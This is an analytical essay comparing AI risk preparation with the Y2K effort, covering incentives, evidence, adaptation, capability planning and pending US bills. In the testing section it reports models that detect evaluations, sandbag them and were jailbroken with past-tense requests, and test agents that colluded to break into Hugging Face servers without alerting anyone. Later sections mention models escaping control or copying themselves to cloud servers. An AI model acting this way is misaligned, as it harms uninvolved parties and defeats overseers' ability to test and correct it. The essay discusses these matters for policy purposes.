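Fixed compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. That is a good reason to write rules that apply only to large developers, as California's 2025 law does, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real.

Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but says commercial interests inflated the fear of it. He thinks executives now present AI as unstoppable to justify huge investments, layoffs and deregulation. He cites Stanford figures for private AI investment in the United States, which reached $285.9 billion in 2025, nearly three times what the country spent on Y2K, before adjusting for inflation. But this money went into building AI rather than precautions against it, so it cannot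 show that anyone is preparing too much.

Strom thinks the fear helps build support for regulation. Willies thinks it helps to sell AI, and wants more regulation, including rules against deceptive claims. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) suggests a simpler motive, that scare stories bring the industry attention and investment. Any of these motives could make a company exaggerate but, as with the cyberattack warnings, none of them shows that the danger is imaginary.

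Other sceptics point to the record of past predictions. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that prominent people expected chemical weapons to wipe out European civilisation and, in 1979, predicted a third world war. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds the famines that writers predicted in the 1960s. These failures are a good reason to distrust precise odds like Hubinger's. But the lists leave out warnings that people acted on, such as those about the ozone layer, and they could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

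*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a blog post based on Thomas's lecture, presents the opposite view. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) Its author, who works on software maintenance tools, considers Y2K a disaster that humanity avoided through early, coordinated work, and hopes AI will go the same way. Noonan drew on both views in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, written in late 2023. She wanted people to treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real", which assumes that the original danger was not real.

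Even if the blog post is right about Y2K, the success of that effort may be hard to repeat. According to the post and the comments on it, the work was easier because there was no adversary, it had an end date, and anyone could change a clock to see what would happen.

### The same model in many places

Y2K was a technology-wide problem because many systems shared the same flaw, and AI products could share flaws too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, warns that products in health care, finance and education rely on a small number of models. A fault in one model can therefore affect every product that relies on it. Models that different companies developed separately may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

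During Y2K, a factory gained little from a spare controller of the same design. A hospital would likewise gain little from a backup AI product that uses the same model as the first. Tang recommends small models and the freedom to switch between them, which would help if one supplier failed. To be safe from a weakness that many models share, the hospital also needs to be able to work without AI for a while.

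### No date, and no finished repair

Y2K managers could plan backwards from 1 January 2000. The AI warnings are specific to a decade at best, and a few quiet years would hardly test them. Suppose an observer considers two cases equally likely. In one, there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years. In the other, there is no danger. Three quiet years would lower the observer's probability that the danger is real from 50 percent to only 49 percent. Precautions could therefore continue for decades without either side having to admit it was wrong.

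A trigger can partly replace a fixed date like Y2K's. Several AI companies have made *if-then commitments*, in which they set a threshold for a dangerous capability and state what they will do if a model reaches it, without having to predict when that will happen. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. The Y2K lesson about writing down in advance what evidence would change the plan still applies, but somebody independent has to check the evidence.

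Programmers also knew how to correct a date. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended or explain why the systems produce particular outputs. AI developers also have to keep paying for this work, because every new model may have new faults. By contrast, a commenter on the blog post noted that Y2K, acid rain and the ozone hole each needed a one-time investment that companies could make over several years.

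This weakens the advantage of starting late. Waiting for better safety tools makes sense if the danger stays the same, but companies keep releasing more capable models. Some releases are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall all the copies.

An inventory of AI uses would be useful even if no repair were available. Bengio and colleagues note that developers and regulators struggle to track all the uses of a given model. A hospital or government department could at least list its own uses, as organisations listed their computers before 2000, so it would know what to switch off if somebody found a serious fault.

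### Tests that are harder to trust

When Chrysler set its clocks forward to test for Y2K failures, its security system could not detect that it was being tested. But some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently. In experiments, models have also deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

A model can pass a test and fail in use even if it isn't deceiving its testers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they produced more conspiracy theories and unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. In another experiment, people got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

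A test of an AI model can prove more when the model succeeds at something dangerous than when it fails. A model that breaks into a well-defended network clearly has that ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been asked in the wrong way. A Y2K test was more conclusive whether the program passed or failed, at least if the program was simple.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tang writes that hundreds of agents colluded and none tried to notify a human. Strom replies that the agents were following instructions in a defective test environment. Both accounts may be right, and either way the test harmed a company that had no part in it. Organisations should still test systems before relying on them, but the most capable models need stronger containment than a Y2K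 test did.

### Adversaries, and owners who profit from the danger

Nobody was trying to make the Y2K repairs fail, but people do attack AI systems, and some researchers worry that a model might itself resist control. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards could help criminals, as publishing new weaknesses in cryptography could, so the details should go first to the developer and to the people who have to defend against an attack.

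The owners' incentives differ even more. In 1999 no bank wanted to keep its date fault, and the only drawback of fixing it was the work involved. AI developers, by contrast, sell the capabilities that create the risk. Removing information about viruses from a model might stop a terrorist, but it would also hinder medical students.

Suppose a company can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model three months early, without more safety work. The early release adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. But the company could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, so its own expected loss is:

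0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

The company gains $400 million on average by releasing early, although the expected harm to others is twice its extra earnings.

Developers have some commercial reasons to be careful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that safety concerns have become a leading obstacle to AI adoption. But customers care most about failures that would affect them, and they may not pay extra to protect strangers.

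Competition is another problem. Tang argues that if one company stops voluntarily, a less careful rival will pull ahead. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI development. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures.

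Tang's model is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Tang writes that investors made managers change refrigerants only after the treaty had set an end date. The treaty is a closer comparison to AI than Y2K is, because the companies were profiting from the harmful product. But they could sell other refrigerants instead, while nobody has a substitute for AI that keeps all its useful abilities without the dangerous ones.

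Publicity, audits and disclosure persuaded many companies to repair the Y2K bug because a failure would have hurt the companies themselves. The same measures can expose a careless AI developer, but removing the profit from carelessness requires liability or rules that also bind the developer's competitors.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide whether to impose such rules before they know how serious the danger is. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. In the February 2026 edition of their report, they write that acting too early "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable". They do not recommend a particular policy.

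Rules based on training computation show how early action can go wrong. Some governments decide which models to regulate by setting a threshold for the computation used to train them. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. A model below the threshold may therefore be more capable than the people who wrote the rule expected.

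A government that waits for outside proof could wait a long time, because some of the missing evidence will not appear by itself. Developers know what went wrong during training and testing, but much of this information is private. Independent researchers can't repeat the work because the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a report in September 2024, around the time he vetoed a bill to regulate advanced AI models. The report argued for *anticipatory governance*, which means setting rules before the harm appears. Its draft warned that waiting for stronger evidence might make some harms impossible to prevent. It also described a "missed opportunity" to secure the internet, whose weaknesses researchers had supposedly identified long before 1988, when a program called the Morris worm spread across the network.

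The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, called this bad history in a review of the draft. The draft's evidence included a 1976 article about 339 computer crimes, but neither the internet nor the smartphone existed then. Even a regulator who foresaw some of the later problems would not have known how to prevent them by design. The reviewer thought early controls would have protected telephone monopolies and produced a clumsier network. On this view, society does better by correcting problems as they arise, and nobody can usefully plan more than three or four years ahead.

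A warning about insecure computers did not explain how to build a secure internet. With Y2K, by contrast, the failure followed from arithmetic, so a programmer in 1970 could have worked out exactly what two-digit years would do in 2000 and how to prevent it. Warnings about advanced AI are somewhere in between. Researchers can already demonstrate some faults, such as models that behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, but they cannot show what those faults will lead to in a more capable model.

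The limit of three or four years is a weaker objection than it seems, because most Y2K repairs took place within about that time. Coxon's warning was also about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, so a government could act on it without claiming to know what AI will be like in 2050.

Some of the review is out of date. The reviewer saw no evidence that the most advanced models had made a major difference to harms such as malware, but by December 2026, AI models had broken into a hardened test network for less than $200. The advice to regulate particular uses of AI, such as flight control, is still sensible where the danger comes from the use, but it does not help much against somebody who uses a general model to attack a power company.

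The reviewer did like the draft's idea of looking at *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people already face from older technology. This avoids blaming AI for crimes that a search engine already made easy. But Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions can build up. If each of ten releases independently adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster, the total chance is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent

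A regulator that looked at each release alone might approve all ten.

### Adapting to what AI can do

Making society harder to harm is one way to act without first settling how dangerous AI will become. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this alongside controls on the models, because they argued that such controls become less practical as more people can build powerful systems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

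Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five stages. Somebody develops a capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on models act on the first two stages, while *adaptation* acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy, in their terms.

One example is a criminal who sends convincing emails to a company's staff to steal its secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. To limit the damage from a successful theft, it can keep some false documents among the real ones.

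These measures multiply one another. Suppose a company faces 20 attempts a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million:

20 × 0.10 × $1 million = $2 million a year

If the company halves the number of attempts, the success rate and the cost of each success, the expected loss falls to an eighth:

10 × 0.05 × $0.5 million = $250,000 a year

Remedies for attacks on infrastructure include backup power and practice in restarting the electricity grid. For AI systems that make important decisions, suggestions include requiring human approval, auditing the decisions and removing a harmful system from its role. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim to have shown which of their examples are worthwhile, and removing a system may not work if it can resist. Adaptation is more convincing as a defence against criminals using AI than against an AI that has escaped control.

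It also takes time. Society needed decades to reduce smoking after people understood the harm. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also recommend *staged release*, in which a developer gives access to small groups before everyone else. The schemes that gave selected defenders early access to new models in 2026 followed this idea, though the head start was short.

Governments and companies have adopted some of the other measures, such as faster patching and household supplies, but mostly to protect against a wider range of emergencies. Bengio and colleagues found that industry-linked programmes had promised tens of millions of dollars for resilience to AI. They also found little evidence about how well most of the measures work against AI-related harm.

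In *Preparedness*, Vighi (2026) objects that preparation may protect the economic system that created the risk. This concern is fair when hospitals and households pay to defend themselves while developers keep the profits. A government could reduce this unfairness by charging developers part of the cost, but hospitals would still need backups.

### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

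Governments usually prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. Britain ranked influenza as its top pandemic risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out new risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what people fear from AI.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting from what a government would need to be able to do. They published their method in August 2026, borrowing from American defence and emergency planning. It has four steps:

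1. Collect varied scenarios for four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the outcome, and looked for scenarios across all 2³ = 8 combinations.
2. List what a government might do and what it would act on, for example "contain" and "computing power".
3. Judge each capability in each scenario. Does it apply, could a competent government improvise it in time, and is there a substitute? They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
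4. Choose capabilities by a stated rule, such as those that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects.

The full exercise pairs each of 65 capabilities with each of 28 scenarios, for a total of 1,820 pairs. The researchers had time to rate only 13 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. The results therefore illustrate the method and are not a guide to spending.

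In the pilot, coordination was useful nearly everywhere but seldom enough to stop a crisis. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under every rule except one, which counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing the deployment of AI ranked first, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, while bringing institutions together qualified in only 4 percent.

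Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work is:

0.9¹² = 28 percent

A government could spend a lot on 11 of them and still fail. Partial preparation was more useful for Y2K, because each repaired system helped even if another broke.

Choosing scenarios is still a form of prediction. Of the 15 scenarios the United States used for emergency planning, 12 were about terrorism, so the resulting list favoured equipment and skills for responding to terrorist attacks. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this by stating in advance which features they use, but they admit that another team would have chosen different ones. Their method also gives no way to decide when a government should start paying for a capability it does not yet need.

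### Reporting, emergency powers and the bills in Congress

Of these proposals, incident reporting has made the most progress. Bernardi and colleagues recommended it in 2024, and several places have since made it law:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting under California's SB-53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Incident reporting under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | In force since 2 August 2026 |
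| Incident reporting under New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 |
| Company safety frameworks | 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily |
| Outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised this in September 2026 |
| National assessment of emergency capabilities | Britain assessed 23 in 2026, but no body is responsible for working out what AI crises require |

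A report is useful only if the government that receives it can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials would need to know who should detect this, which agency is in charge and what law lets them inspect the cloud company or order a shutdown. Current reporting laws depend on somebody being able to take these steps but don't specify who. Governments built their response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis and for COVID after each crisis had begun.

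Three proposals in the US Congress would fill part of the gap. Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
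- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These provisions mostly act on models before or at release, whereas Bernardi and colleagues wanted more attention to what happens afterwards. The power to block a release would not by itself stop a model that had already escaped. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give developers a financial reason to avoid harming strangers, at least up to the amount they could pay.

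Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In 2026, only eight months passed between the first time a model beat the British government's small, weakly defended test network and the report that models had beaten its hardest one. To help the law keep up with AI, Congress could start the simplest duties sooner.

### What would be worth paying for anyway?

If the worst warnings are wrong, a precaution is worth its cost only if it has more ordinary benefits. The "no-regret" measures of Mengesha and colleagues do not necessarily have such benefits, because every scenario in their collection is at least a national crisis. A measure could score well across those scenarios and still be useless if no such crisis happens.

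The cheapest suggestions for preparing for an AI crisis would probably be useful even if no such crisis came. A government can name a lead agency for each type of AI crisis, and check that it knows whom to call at the main companies, without spending much more money. The same contacts would help during an ordinary cloud outage. Backups and practice in working without AI are also useful when a supplier goes bankrupt or a storm cuts the internet connection.

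Reporting is worth a moderate cost because it would help show whether the warnings are exaggerated. Sceptics have as much reason to want this as anyone else. The Internet Governance Project, which opposes most early regulation, supported legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks policymakers to get more evidence from developers. During Y2K, organisations kept quiet about faults they had already corrected, and few counted the systems that worked. AI reports should avoid these gaps by including near misses and how widely people use the model, so that researchers can calculate a failure rate.

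Approval before release is harder to justify on ordinary benefits alone. Suppose a review delays a useful model by a month, which costs the economy $2 billion. If the worst possible accident would cost $1 trillion, the review breaks even if it lowers the chance of that accident by 0.2 percentage points. If the worst accident would cost only $20 billion, the review has to lower the chance by 10 percentage points, which is unlikely for most models. A regulator could limit the waste by reviewing only models that show dangerous abilities in early tests, and ending the reviews if reviewers keep finding nothing the developer had missed. Limits on how fast capabilities grow would delay many useful models at once, so the case for them depends even more on the severe warnings being right.

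A government can keep emergency powers in reserve at little expense, but it could misuse them. A power to shut down data centres might save lives if a model escaped, but it might also let a president silence a company or an opponent. Strom's fear of central control over AI is therefore relevant, even if one rejects his theory that somebody staged the alarm. Legislators could require a court to review each order within days, and could make orders expire unless the legislature renews them. The August 2026 method includes concentration of power among its four crises, so planners could also check whether a proposed power would make any of those scenarios worse.
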